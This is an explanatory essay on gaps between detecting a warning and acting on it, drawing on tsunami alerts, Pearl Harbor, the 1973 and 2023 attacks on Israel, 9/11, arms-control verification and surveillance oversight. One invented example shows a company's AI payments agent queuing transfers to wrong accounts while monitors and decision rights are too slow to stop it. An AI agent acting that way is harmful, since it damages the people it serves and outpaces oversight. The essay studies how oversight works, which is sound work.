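# Gaps between detecting a warning and being able to act on it in oversight systems

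## What is the gap between a warning and a response?

Oversight systems exist so that somebody can step in before harm occurs. Their *monitors*, the people or software that watch for signs of danger, may track aircraft on radar, troops near a border, nuclear material in storage, or an AI model working inside a company's network. A *warning* is information, delivered to someone, that a harm is under way or likely. A *response* is an action that prevents, stops or limits that harm. The *warning-response gap* occurs when a monitor correctly detects a danger but no adequate response follows in time. The phrase comes from research on preventing wars, but the gap also occurs in other fields where one group watches and another has to act.

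An *overseer* is a body whose job is to check another's conduct, such as a committee, court, inspector or regulator. A *responder* is the person or team that others expect to act on a warning. In a small workshop, the person who smells smoke also grabs the extinguisher, but in a government or large company, the person who sees the warning sign and the person allowed to act on it can work in different buildings, report to different superiors and never have met.

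Intelligence officers disagree about whether a warning that leads to no action has any worth. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote a classic American handbook on warning during the Cold War, reportedly held that "warning is useless unless it results in action to forestall disaster". *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study of warning in the US intelligence agencies, contrasts this with the handbook of the Pentagon's Defense Warning Network, which defines a warning as successful if it makes a decision possible, including a decision not to act. The second standard is fairer to a leader who weighs a warning and concludes that preventing the harm would be worse than the harm itself. But officials can easily abuse it by describing any inaction afterwards as a decision. This is why the definition above includes the word "adequate". Doing nothing is adequate only if somebody with the authority to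 decide actually weighed the harm against the downsides of preventing it.

### From sign to action

Five steps lie between the first sign and a prevented harm.

1. Detect: a sensor, a program or a person registers a sign.
2. Interpret: somebody works out what the sign means and how likely the harm is.
3. Deliver: the conclusion reaches a person who can do something about it.
4. Decide: that person chooses to act, or chooses not to.
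5. Act: somebody carries out the response, and it takes effect.

A CIA study that Proctor summarises describes much the same sequence as a "fragile chain of warning", because a break at any step can lead to failure. UNDRR's *Early warning system*, the UN disaster-reduction office's definition of the term, includes preparedness to respond in the warning system itself, along with knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, and communication. It adds that a failure in one of these could cause the whole system to fail.

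Detecting, interpreting and delivering a warning are work with information, and better instruments or more analysts usually improve them. Deciding and acting depend on authority, means and willingness, and the lack of any one is enough to stop a response. Authority comes from *decision rights*, the rules on who may order a given action, such as stopping a test or withdrawing a model. Means are the tools, staff and access needed for the action. An inspector with full legal power to close a plant achieves little if the plant's managers control the gates. Willingness is the responder's readiness to accept the downsides of acting, and people with ample authority and means often lack it.

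### Missed, disbelieved or blocked

After a disaster, people tend to say that "the warnings failed", which can mean at least three things. Perhaps nobody noticed the sign. Perhaps a monitor noticed it and passed it on, but the recipient did not believe it. Henry Kissinger, as US national security adviser, is supposed to have told the intelligence agencies, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Or perhaps the recipient believed the warning but lacked the authority, means or time to act on it.

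Most failures can be classified by what would have changed the outcome. If a better sensor would have changed it, the failure was a missed sign. If a better sensor would not have helped but believing the warning at once would have, the problem was disbelief. If even immediate belief would have changed nothing, something blocked the response. The last two categories overlap a little, since people who are reluctant to respond find it easier to doubt the warning. The distinction matters because the remedies are very different. Better monitoring helps with missed signs, but when the response is blocked it only produces more warnings that the organisation cannot use. Disbelief calls for more credible messengers, and a blocked response calls for powers, tools and rehearsal.

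In the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, seismic signals set off alarms at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii at 3:07 p.m. local time, according to a log published afterwards by NOAA (2004), the US ocean and weather agency that runs the centre. At 3:14 the centre issued a bulletin reporting no threat to Pacific coasts, and at about 3:15 the waves began to strike northern Sumatra. A second bulletin at 4:04 raised the estimated magnitude to 8.5 and mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre. The waves reached Sri Lanka, India and Thailand at about 4:45. NOAA was still verifying the wave times when it published the log. India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives did not belong to the Pacific network and received neither bulletin. The centre's director, Charles McCreery, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded*, "We don't have contacts in our address book"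 for that part of the world.

Better sensors alone would probably have saved few people from the Indian Ocean tsunami, though sensors together with contacts and prepared coastal towns might have saved a great many. The ocean had no tsunami buoys, so the scientists in Hawaii could suspect a wave but not confirm one. Buoys would have let them confirm it, but they would still have had no contacts to send the warning to. In northern Sumatra, the waves landed about eight minutes after the alarm, so hardly any chain of messages could have been quick enough. NOAA says people on such coasts must know what to do when they feel the ground shake. Testing whether a better sensor would help works best when only the sensor is improved and everything else stays the same, so that any change in the outcome can be traced to it. Countries around the ocean later worked on the other links too, and NOAA records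 that they now have national centres that receive messages, assess threats and issue warnings.

### The time budget

A responder with authority, means and willingness can still be too late. The *time budget* is the time between the first detectable sign and the harm, and every step has to fit inside it:

*time to detect + time to interpret + time to deliver + time to decide + time to act < time to harm*

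Fire engineers use a similar inequality. CFPA Europe's *Fire safety engineering concerning evacuation from buildings* (2023), a guideline from a group of national fire-protection bodies, compares the time until smoke and heat overwhelm people in a room with the time they need to get out. The time they need is the sum of detection, alarm, "pre-movement" and travel times. The designer must leave a margin between the two totals because both are estimates. Pre-movement time runs from the alarm to the first step towards an exit, while people notice the alarm, work out what it means and decide what to do. Training shortens this time, and designers have to allow more of it in hotels, where guests may be asleep.

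People who guard nuclear material measure their response time from the first alarm. According to Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, a slide course from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, this time must be shorter than the time the intruder still needs. Every route into a site therefore has a critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. A sensor beyond that point can be useless even if it works perfectly. Aragon shows three ways the guards can be too late, of which only the first calls for a better sensor: the alarm comes late, the barriers delay the intruder too briefly, or the guards are slow.

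In an invented example, an AI agent that handles a company's payments starts to queue transfers to the wrong accounts. The bank will release the queue in 240 minutes, after which the money can't be recovered. Monitoring software flags the transfers after 40 minutes. An analyst takes 20 minutes to rule out an innocent explanation and another 10 to reach the engineer on duty. The engineer could suspend the agent and cancel the queue in 15 minutes, but only the finance director may halt payments. The director is on a plane, so getting a decision takes 210 minutes.

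| Minutes | As things stand | Detection time halved | Engineer may act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Interpret | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Deliver | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decide | 210 | 210 | 5 |
| Act | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 295 | 275 | 90 |
| Time to harm | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Outcome | 55 too late | 35 too late | 150 to spare |

Halving the detection time would not help the company respond in time. Even with instant detection, it would be 15 minutes late, because the other four steps take 255 minutes. If interpreting, delivering, deciding and acting together take longer than the time to harm, no improvement in detection can close the gap. The company could also gain more time to respond, as a barrier does for guards. If the bank held transfers to unfamiliar accounts for another two hours, the slow chain would finish with 65 minutes to spare.

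In real chains, steps overlap and their lengths vary from one night to the next. Fixed numbers also hide a trade-off. In the Defense Warning Network's model, which Proctor reproduces, a threat becomes less ambiguous as it approaches, but the room for preventing it shrinks. The time analysts spend becoming certain leaves less time for everything else.

### Deciding before the alarm

In the table's last column, the decision takes five minutes because somebody made most of it weeks earlier. A *pre-authorised response* is an action that responders may or must take once a trigger is met, without asking for new permission. A *trigger* is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated response. For the payments agent, it might be ten queued transfers to accounts the company has never paid. The *default action* is what happens if nobody decides within the time allowed. Every system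 has one, even if nobody chose it, and at the invented company the default is to send the money.

A sensible trigger is based on a *decision threshold*, the probability of harm above which acting is better than waiting. In the simplest case, each response costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if harm would otherwise occur, so acting pays once the probability of harm exceeds *C/L*. If a needless halt costs the company $2,000 in late fees and the wrong transfers would cost $200,000, the threshold is 1%, and the engineer should act even while the analyst still thinks an innocent explanation is far more likely. Many such halts will be responses to *false alarms*, warnings of a harm that is neither under way nor coming. The literature that Proctor reviews is divided on how much this matters. One view is that people forgive a false alarm much more readily than a miss; another is that repeated false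 alarms dull everyone's reactions. If the second view is right, *C* is larger than the late fees, and the threshold should be higher.

Detectors along the tracks of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail operator, used to ring a bell in the control centre when they sensed an earthquake, and supervisors decided whether to radio the train operators to brake. BART made the braking automatic in about 2011, and in August 2012 it connected the system to more than 200 seismic stations across northern California. According to BART's *Earthquake Safety*, the system acts when the calculated shaking intensity exceeds IV on the Modified Mercalli scale, which grades shaking by its effects. It slows trains to 27 miles per hour, which takes about 20 seconds from a top speed of 70. The system gives at most about 50 seconds of warning, and none for an earthquake centred under the network. Even with the longest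 warning, a supervisor would have had only about 30 seconds to hear the bell, understand it and reach every train. Trains now slow by default, and supervisors decide afterwards whether to stop them.

*Readiness* means having the staff, tools, authority and practice to carry out a response now, and an *exercise* is a rehearsal of the response, from a discussion around a table to a full unannounced drill. BART rehearses its automatic braking every quarter with a simulated earthquake during normal passenger service. There is little evidence from real earthquakes. The system activated for a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Napa in 2014, but it was 3:20 in the morning and no trains were running. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), trains also slowed automatically for a magnitude 4.0 earthquake in Oakland in August 2015. These events show that the trigger sets off the response, but neither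 tested whether slower trains stay on the rails in a large earthquake.

### Why monitoring comes first

Organisations commonly build the monitoring first and leave the response for later. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), Alexander George and Jane Holl found that some specialists in preventing wars refined the signs of a coming conflict, while what a government might do on seeing them was a separate subject. George and Holl also studied why leaders put off acting on warnings, and Fred Iklé had asked in 1961 what follows once an arms-control inspector detects a violation. Both questions concern what happens after a warning, but the separation between monitoring and response starts earlier, when somebody draws up the project and its budget.

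Ordinary incentives probably explain much of this gap. One team can build a monitor, test it against past cases and show within months that it works. A response needs the consent of people outside that team, including operators who will lose revenue and officials who must give up some discretion. Its value also shows only in a rare emergency. An accurate forecast may not be enough to move leaders, though it is easy to assume that it will be. Forecasts of civil conflict improved, but their developers kept complaining that decision-makers made little use of them.

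Disaster warning systems show a similar lag, though not a uniform one. UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All* reports that fewer than half of the countries with early warning systems have access to adequate information about their risks, and even fewer have laws and regulations for emergency response. However, *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025), from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), identifies knowledge of risk, not response, as the least developed element worldwide. WMO also reports that disaster mortality is nearly six times lower in countries with more comprehensive systems than in those with limited ones. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of preparing a response, because the least developed countries have the least comprehensive systems and poverty itself raises death tolls.

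The UN's 2022 plan to extend early warning to everyone budgeted for warning and response together. Of the $3.1 billion planned over five years, $1.18 billion was for observation and forecasting and $1 billion was for preparedness and response, according to the trade magazine Meteorological Technology International. It presumably helped that the UN already defined an early warning system as including the response.

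## What happened when armed forces had the warning and could not use it?

In Hawaii in 1941, Israel in 1973, the United States in 2001 and Israel again in 2023, somebody picked up signs of an attack beforehand, but the defenders were still unready when it came. Armed forces should be good at acting on warnings because, unlike the tsunami scientists in Hawaii, they own both the sensors and the means of response, and a single chain of command is supposed to connect them. People still disagree about how much of the failure lay in the warning and how much in the response.

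### Two uses of radar

In the summer of 1940, German bombers could reach southern England within minutes of leaving the French coast. The Royal Air Force (RAF) met them with the Dowding system, named after Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. Coastal radar stations reported to a Filter Room at Bentley Priory, Dowding's headquarters near London. According to the Bentley Priory Museum, the staff there filtered the reports and passed the results to operations rooms at headquarters, group and sector level. Controllers in the sector rooms then sent up fighters and directed them by radio.

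The controllers knew how long each response would take. MiGFlug's *The Radar Net That Won the Battle of Britain*, a popular history on a company website, describes a board of lamps showing which squadrons could take off within 20, five or two minutes. A clock divided the hour into coloured five-minute bands, and plotters marked each track in the current colour so that the map showed how old each report was. The fastest response, from a blip on a screen to fighters climbing, took four minutes, according to MiGFlug's *The Radar Wall That Won the Battle of Britain*.

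On 15 August 1940, German aircraft from Norway and Denmark attacked north-east England, which their planners believed was lightly defended. Radar stations detected them at long range, the Filter Room passed on the plots, and squadrons took off in good time to intercept, according to *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations*, a page on a Battle of Britain history site. Haynes, a publisher of technical manuals, says interception rates above 90% were not uncommon by the end of the Battle of Britain, compared with a typical 30% in the Battle of France, when the RAF had no such control system. That comparison probably overstates how much the control rooms helped, since the squadrons in France were also caught in a chaotic retreat and had much poorer radar cover.

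The US Army had radar in Hawaii too, but had built much less of a system for using what it detected. On 7 December 1941, operators were due to switch off the mobile set at Opana, on the north shore of Oahu, at 7:00 a.m. Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott still had it running at 7:02 because the truck taking them to breakfast was late, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. They saw a larger group of blips than ever before and telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter. Elliott later said the group was 137 miles out to sea.

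Most of the centre's staff had gone off duty at 7:00. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* names two people still there, Private Joseph McDonald and Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on only his second shift at the centre. Tyler had heard that American B-17 bombers were on their way from California and told the radar operators not to worry about the formation they had detected. They tracked it until about 7:40, when they lost it in background interference. The attack began at about 7:55.

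The first failure was in interpreting the warning. Tyler guessed wrong, though the centre gave him little to check his guess against. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser quotes the writer Thurston Clarke, who says the Army had not set up approach lanes to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Clarke blames Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army's commander in Hawaii, who did not understand radar and doubted its value.

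A correct guess would still have left only 53 minutes before the attack, and the Army kept its fighters in Hawaii on four-hour alert, meaning that they would take that long to arm and launch. A British squadron at five minutes' notice could easily have used such a warning. Some American fighters could launch in less than four hours, since a few pilots did take off during the raid. Fifty minutes would also have let gun crews reach their posts and sailors close watertight doors. An immediate alarm would therefore probably have saved lives and ships, even if it could not have put a proper fighter defence over the harbour.

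### Israel, October 1973

Israel's war plans in 1973 depended on early warning. The country kept a small standing army and relied on reservists, whom it had to call up, equip and move to the front. Military Intelligence had promised at least 48 hours' notice of war. By most accounts the army needed two to three days to get its reserves to both fronts at full strength, so even the promised notice left no time to spare.

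In early October, Egyptian and Syrian forces massed near the ceasefire lines, and Egypt called its movements an exercise. On 4 October, the families of Soviet advisers began to leave both countries. On 5 October, aerial photographs showed an exceptional build-up along the Suez Canal. The chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on its highest alert and sent more tanks to the Golan Heights, but intelligence officers still judged war unlikely and the government did not call up the reserves.

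Shortly before 4 a.m. on 6 October, Zvi Zamir, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, reported that war would start that day, around sunset. Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian source, had told him so in London. At about 8 a.m. Elazar asked Prime Minister Golda Meir for a full mobilisation. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted a smaller one. Between 9 and 9:30 Meir approved a call-up of at least 100,000 reservists. She refused a pre-emptive air strike. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m., roughly four hours earlier than the Israelis expected.

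| | Hours |
|---|---|
| Notice that the war plans assumed | 48 |
| Time to mobilise in full | 48 to 72 |
| Notice received | about 10 |
| From approval of the call-up to the attack | under 5 |

Fewer than 200 Israeli tanks on the Golan faced more than a thousand Syrian ones, and fewer than 500 soldiers held the strongpoints along the Suez Canal. Commanders in Sinai had planned to move most of their tanks forward in the late afternoon, so few were in position when the attack began at 2 p.m. The first reservists reached the Golan that night and Sinai the next day. Israel's first large counter-attack in Sinai, on 8 October, failed.

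Here the delay in interpreting the warnings used up the time needed to mobilise. An hour saved in the meeting with Meir would have helped a little, but by 4 a.m. no decision could have put the whole army in place by the afternoon. The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry, reported in 1974 that Military Intelligence had plenty of warning signs but misread them. It also found no basis for the promise of notice on which the army had built its plans, and criticised the lack of a detailed plan for holding the line with regular troops alone. That last finding seems the most useful for anyone designing a response, because even with excellent analysts, an army whose plan depends on 48 hours' notice also needs a plan for ten hours' notice.

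The quality of the final warning is still disputed. Eli Zeira, who ran Military Intelligence at the time, later argued that Marwan was a double agent who meant to deceive Israel. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph holds that Marwan was genuine and that his message, though late, gave Israel hours that helped save the Golan. Meir wrote afterwards that she should have ordered the call-up on 5 October. That would have given the army a day or more, still much less than the plans assumed.

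### The United States, 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry that published its final report in 2004, reconstructed the air defence of that morning from tapes, logs and radar data. The controllers who followed the four hijacked airliners worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The fighters answered to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, through its north-eastern sector, known as NEADS. Under the hijack protocol, a request for fighters had to take this route:

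1. The controller tells a supervisor, and word goes up through management to FAA headquarters.
2. The hijack coordinator at headquarters calls the military command centre in the Pentagon.
3. That centre asks the Office of the Secretary of Defense for approval.
4. The approval goes down NORAD's chain of command to the fighters.

The fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. The protocol contained no plan to intercept. Its drafters had assumed that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify, that there would be time to go through both chains of command, and that the hijackers would not intend to crash it.

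| Flight | FAA staff suspect a hijacking | Military hears | Crash | Notice of hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:47 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 | none |
| American 77 | 9:21 | 9:34, as "lost" | 9:38 | none |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 | none |

NEADS had nine minutes' warning of American 11 only because the FAA's Boston centre skipped the protocol and telephoned it directly, after trying an alert site in Atlantic City that the military had closed. The NEADS commander asked Major General Larry Arnold for permission to launch, and Arnold recalled answering, "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". Two fighters left Cape Cod, 153 miles from New York, at 8:53, 15 minutes after the call and six after the crash. NORAD had once kept 26 alert sites. By 2001 it had seven in the United States, with two fighters each, and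 NEADS could call on two of those sites.

The FAA had more time to pass on a warning about United 93 than about the other hijacked flights. At 9:32 a controller in Cleveland heard a hijacker say there was a bomb on board, and by 9:34 FAA headquarters knew. At about 9:36 Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base itself. The FAA's national command centre in Herndon, Virginia, replied that people much higher up had to decide. At 9:49 Herndon told headquarters that somebody would have to decide within about ten minutes whether to request fighters. Headquarters replied that everybody had just left the room. Nobody there ever asked the military for help with the flight, which crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after passengers fought back.

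The same agency acted quickly that morning when staff treated a decision as theirs to make. At 9:25, staff at Herndon ordered a nationwide stop to all take-offs while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42, Herndon's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land. Nobody had given that order before, and about 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

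Fighters over Washington would also have needed permission to shoot, which only the president or the secretary of defense could give. At 9:24 NEADS ordered fighters at Langley, Virginia, to take off because of a mistaken report that American 11 was still flying. They were airborne by 9:30 but flew east over the ocean, and were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. Later they circled the capital, and shortly after 10:10 a NEADS officer told them they had no clearance to shoot. At around the same time Vice President Dick Cheney, in the White House shelter, authorised fighters to engage an aircraft that staff there believed was approaching, but that aircraft, United 93, had already crashed.

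Cheney's shootdown order reached NEADS at 10:31, but the commander did not pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications, and two subordinates were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots' orders were still to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, that the pilots had the order. Meanwhile the Secret Service had arranged, outside the military chain of command, for other fighters to leave Andrews Air Force Base, and those pilots did have permission to fire at their own discretion.

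NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped United 93 if the passengers had not. They had testified that the military had 47 minutes' notice of that hijacking and 14 minutes' notice of American 77's, but the tapes contradict both figures. The 9/11 Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. That would have given NORAD six to 16 minutes from the 10:07 call to find the aircraft, obtain authority to shoot, pass it to the pilots and intercept the plane. *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, an earlier Commission staff statement, points out that the Langley fighters were overhead in time but had orders not to shoot. Cheney's order took about 18 minutes to reach NEADS, which suggests that the Commission was right to doubt NORAD's claim.

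Relaying the order faster would also have been dangerous. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was five to ten miles out, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot, but the aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter.

### Israel, the night of 6 to 7 October 2023

Fifty years after the 1973 war, Israel again had roughly ten hours between a warning sign and an attack. The army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, have investigated the night before Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, invaded southern Israel. Press accounts of those inquiries give this sequence:

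- **9:00 p.m.** The Shin Bet reports that dozens of SIM cards, some of them Israeli, have come on in Gaza. Intelligence officers discuss them until 11:30 and note that this happens every few weeks, according to Ynet's *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*.
- **Midnight.** The army learns that the emergency bunker of Muhammad Deif, Hamas's military chief, is in use, writes Fabian, in *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels*. Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, considers three explanations. The most serious is a raid by a few dozen fighters at most, and Finkelman sets a fuller assessment for 10 a.m., The Jerusalem Post reports.
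- **2:30 a.m.** Finkelman moves the assessment up to 3:00.
- **3:30 a.m.** The Shin Bet warns that Hamas might attempt a small, local penetration.
- **4:00 a.m.** The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, confers with Finkelman and the head of operations. They do not raise the alert.
- **6:29 a.m.** Hamas fires a huge barrage of rockets and invades.

The officers took some steps. They recalled brigade commanders but left battalion commanders, who lead troops in the field, on weekend leave. The Shin Bet sent a team of about a dozen to the border, though Fabian reports that its special capabilities were unrelated to stopping an infiltration. At about 4:45 a.m. the air force received orders to send one more drone at once and two attack helicopters by 8 a.m., according to JNS's *IDF embroiled in investigating itself in the wake of Oct. 7*. By 8 a.m. the invasion had been under way for an hour and a half.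 Accounts of these orders conflict. Ynet reports that the air force received requests at 3 a.m. and moved a helicopter south, while Israel National News says commanders later reversed the transfer and never carried out an order to add an Iron Dome air-defence battery.

The officers held back for two reasons. They feared that a visible reinforcement might reveal to Hamas that Israel was monitoring the SIM cards, a valuable secret source. Finkelman also spoke of "miscalculation", meaning that Hamas might mistake Israeli movements for the start of an attack and react. According to Israel Hayom (2026), this concern came mainly from the Shin Bet. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the army's inquiry concluded commanders could have improved readiness without exposing the source. For example, soldiers can man their positions before dawn without being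 told why.

The warning was also poorly communicated. Staff sent a summary at about 3 a.m. to the military secretaries of the prime minister and the defence minister, but nobody checked that anyone had read it, and both leaders stayed asleep. Halevi did not include the air force commander in the 4 a.m. call. Many of those who knew something had only part of the information.

An alert would have reached a thin force. The Gaza Division had 671 soldiers on the line for the holiday, and Hamas killed 157 of them. Military planners had expected an invasion from up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 attack routes, according to DW. At the Paga outpost, the garrison carried out its usual dawn readiness drill that morning, but attackers still got inside within half an hour of the first rockets. According to Ynet's *IDF probe*, which covers the inquiry into that battle, the troops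 had trained mainly for disturbances at the fence and never for a large raid, and were badly short of weapons. One outpost cannot show what a wider alert would have achieved, but it suggests that a few hours' notice, though it might have saved many lives, could not have made up for the missing troops, training and equipment.

Official findings differ on how good the warning was. The army's inquiry judged that a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert, and might at least have disrupted the invasion. Fabian notes that the inquiry meant an alert for a pinpoint attack, not for a war. Officials told JNS for *How Israel's brightest minds failed to sound the alarm* that even the gravest assessments that night fell far short of what Hamas was planning. Michigan Public (2025) reports that, according to the Shin Bet's inquiry, agents had dismissed the 45 SIM cards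 because Hamas had activated a similar number a year earlier.

A panel of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the army's inquiries in November 2025, reached a harsher conclusion: the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert and a significant operational response" (Lappin, 2025, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*). It also said earlier alerts would have let the air force and navy respond faster. The panel found the inquiries uneven in quality, according to All Israel News, and the army began to redo those it judged inadequate.

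These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different evidence. The officials were describing signs from one night, most of which had had innocent explanations in the past. The panel also considered what the army had known for much longer, including "Jericho Wall", Hamas's plan for a mass ground invasion, which the panel said the army had failed to engage with. If the army had taken that plan seriously, its officers would have had reason to interpret the SIM cards differently, and its commanders would have had more than 671 soldiers on the border before any SIM card came on.

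## What can overseers do when they find a violation but cannot stop it?

Unlike armed forces, most overseers cannot act directly against a violation they discover. They usually have to get someone else, often the violator, to change course. A *lever* is anything an overseer can use to do this, such as a vote on a budget or a statement to the press.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied this problem when governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mostly about how to detect secret ones. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Iklé returned to the argument in January 1961 in "After Detection—What?", an article in Foreign Affairs. Forty years later the defence analyst Brad Roberts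 reassessed that article. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, describes the consequences that Iklé considered:

- **World opinion.** Iklé expected little from it, because the public soon forgets.
- **Political and economic sanctions.** These would restrain cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more.
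- **Restorative military measures.** The injured country returns to the military position it would have had without the agreement.
- **Punitive measures.** The injured country goes further, for example with a lasting military build-up.

Iklé thought restorative measures were a weak deterrent because they leave a cheater who gets caught no worse off than before. Suppose cheating is worth *G* to the violator, inspectors detect it with probability *p*, and the injured countries then respond with probability *r*. The response cancels the gain and imposes a penalty *P*. The violator's expected gain is *G − pr(G + P)*, which is positive unless *pr* is at least *G/(G + P)*. If the response only restores the old position, *P* is zero and the expected gain is never negative, however good the inspectors are.

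Suppose the penalty is twice the gain from cheating. To deter cheating, *pr*, the chance of detection (*p*) times the chance that a response follows (*r*), must then exceed one third. Inspectors who catch 90% of violations will not deter anyone if a response follows only 20% of the time, since *pr* is 0.18. Perfect detection would raise it only to 0.20. If a response follows half the time, *pr* is 0.45, which is enough to deter cheating. But *r* tends to be low, because punishment also hurts the country that imposes it. Iklé warned that the punishing country must accept higher defence spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

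Roberts found that by 2001 there were more ways to respond to arms-control violations. The United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for several treaties. Yet Roberts found few cases where anybody had restored compliance, except where the violating government had fallen, as in Russia. Countries far from a violator often felt no threat and saw little reason to contribute to a response. Allies also distrusted American evidence after some poorly supported accusations, although Roberts adds that disputing the evidence was more convenient than acting on it.

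The UN Security Council at first firmly backed its weapons inspectors in Iraq. Then some members began to care more about trading in Iraqi oil than about disarmament, and American leaders hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein left power, even if inspectors found no banned weapons. That gave Saddam much less reason to comply. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted otherwise, a provision meant to keep such splits from blocking a response.

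Later events supported only part of Roberts's analysis. North Korea, the other violator that worried Roberts, left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that did not exist. Iklé's argument leaves out such false alarms, which matter because a government that expects punishment whether or not it cheats has little reason to comply.

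### A senator with a secret

In July 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a secret programme that intercepted international calls and emails of people inside the United States without warrants. CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* reports that only a small group of congressional leaders received such briefings. On 17 July Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, to avoid exposing classified information to Senate staff, according to the campaign group Media Matters (2006). He said that because he was neither a technician nor an attorney, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities".

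Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of his letter to Cheney, according to the Norman Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*. The journalist James Risen, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

Secrecy rules blocked two of the steps between warning and action. Rockefeller could not ask lawyers or engineers to interpret what officials had described, and he could not tell the senators whose votes might have changed it. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, rejected this defence, saying that a senator has "significant tools" and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (Washington Times, 2005). Former vice president Cheney also dismissed the letter as self-protection and said that nobody in the briefings had objected, in an interview reproduced in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*.

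The chairman had a point. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say on the floor, so Rockefeller could have revealed the programme there. But that would have made a secret counterterrorism programme public on the judgement of one senator who had just admitted he could not evaluate it. He could also have tried to cut its funding, but he would have needed votes from colleagues and could not have told most of them what they were voting on.

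The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, and Rockefeller released the letter. In February 2006, according to *Vice Chairman Rockefeller’s Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee’s Failure to Vote* (Rockefeller, 2006), the chairman used a procedural manoeuvre to stop the committee voting on an investigation. In May the administration agreed to brief the full intelligence committees of both houses, which Rockefeller said had taken "way too long" in *Vice Chairman Rockefeller’s Statement on the Administration’s Decision to Brief* (Rockefeller, 2006). Five months of publicity had achieved more than the previous 29 months of private objection, but the programme continued.

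### A court that could close the database

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret to rule on surveillance requests, had much more power over another programme. From May 2006 it let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact and when, but not what people said. The court allowed analysts to search them only for numbers with a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups. The NSA needed the court to renew its permission about every 90 days.

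On 15 January 2009 the government notified the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule. In an order of 2 March by Judge Reggie Walton, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) gave these figures:

| What the NSA did | Scale |
|---|---|
| Compared an "alert list" with new records every day from May 2006 | 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009, only 1,935 of them approved |
| Let 31 analysts search the records over five days in April 2008, without their knowing that they were doing so | 2,373 unapproved numbers |
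| Let an analyst search without the corrected software | 5 unapproved numbers |
| Let two analysts search between December 2008 and January 2009, after retraining and software fixes | 280 unapproved numbers |
| Ran a second automated tool from May 2006 to February 2009 | routine searches, with no total given |

About 89% of the numbers on the alert list lacked approval, but the government had repeatedly told the court that the list met the conditions. Some NSA staff apparently thought the rule applied only to "archived" data, an interpretation that Walton said "strains credulity". The agency also admitted that no one person had fully understood how the system worked.

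In late January the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court raised the possibility of using its contempt powers or referring officials to investigators. The Department of Justice (2009) conceded that the alert list was unauthorised but argued that the court should leave its order unchanged. Judge Walton disagreed, and forty-six days after the first notice he barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence unless the court approved each request. If there was an imminent threat to life, the government could search first but had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

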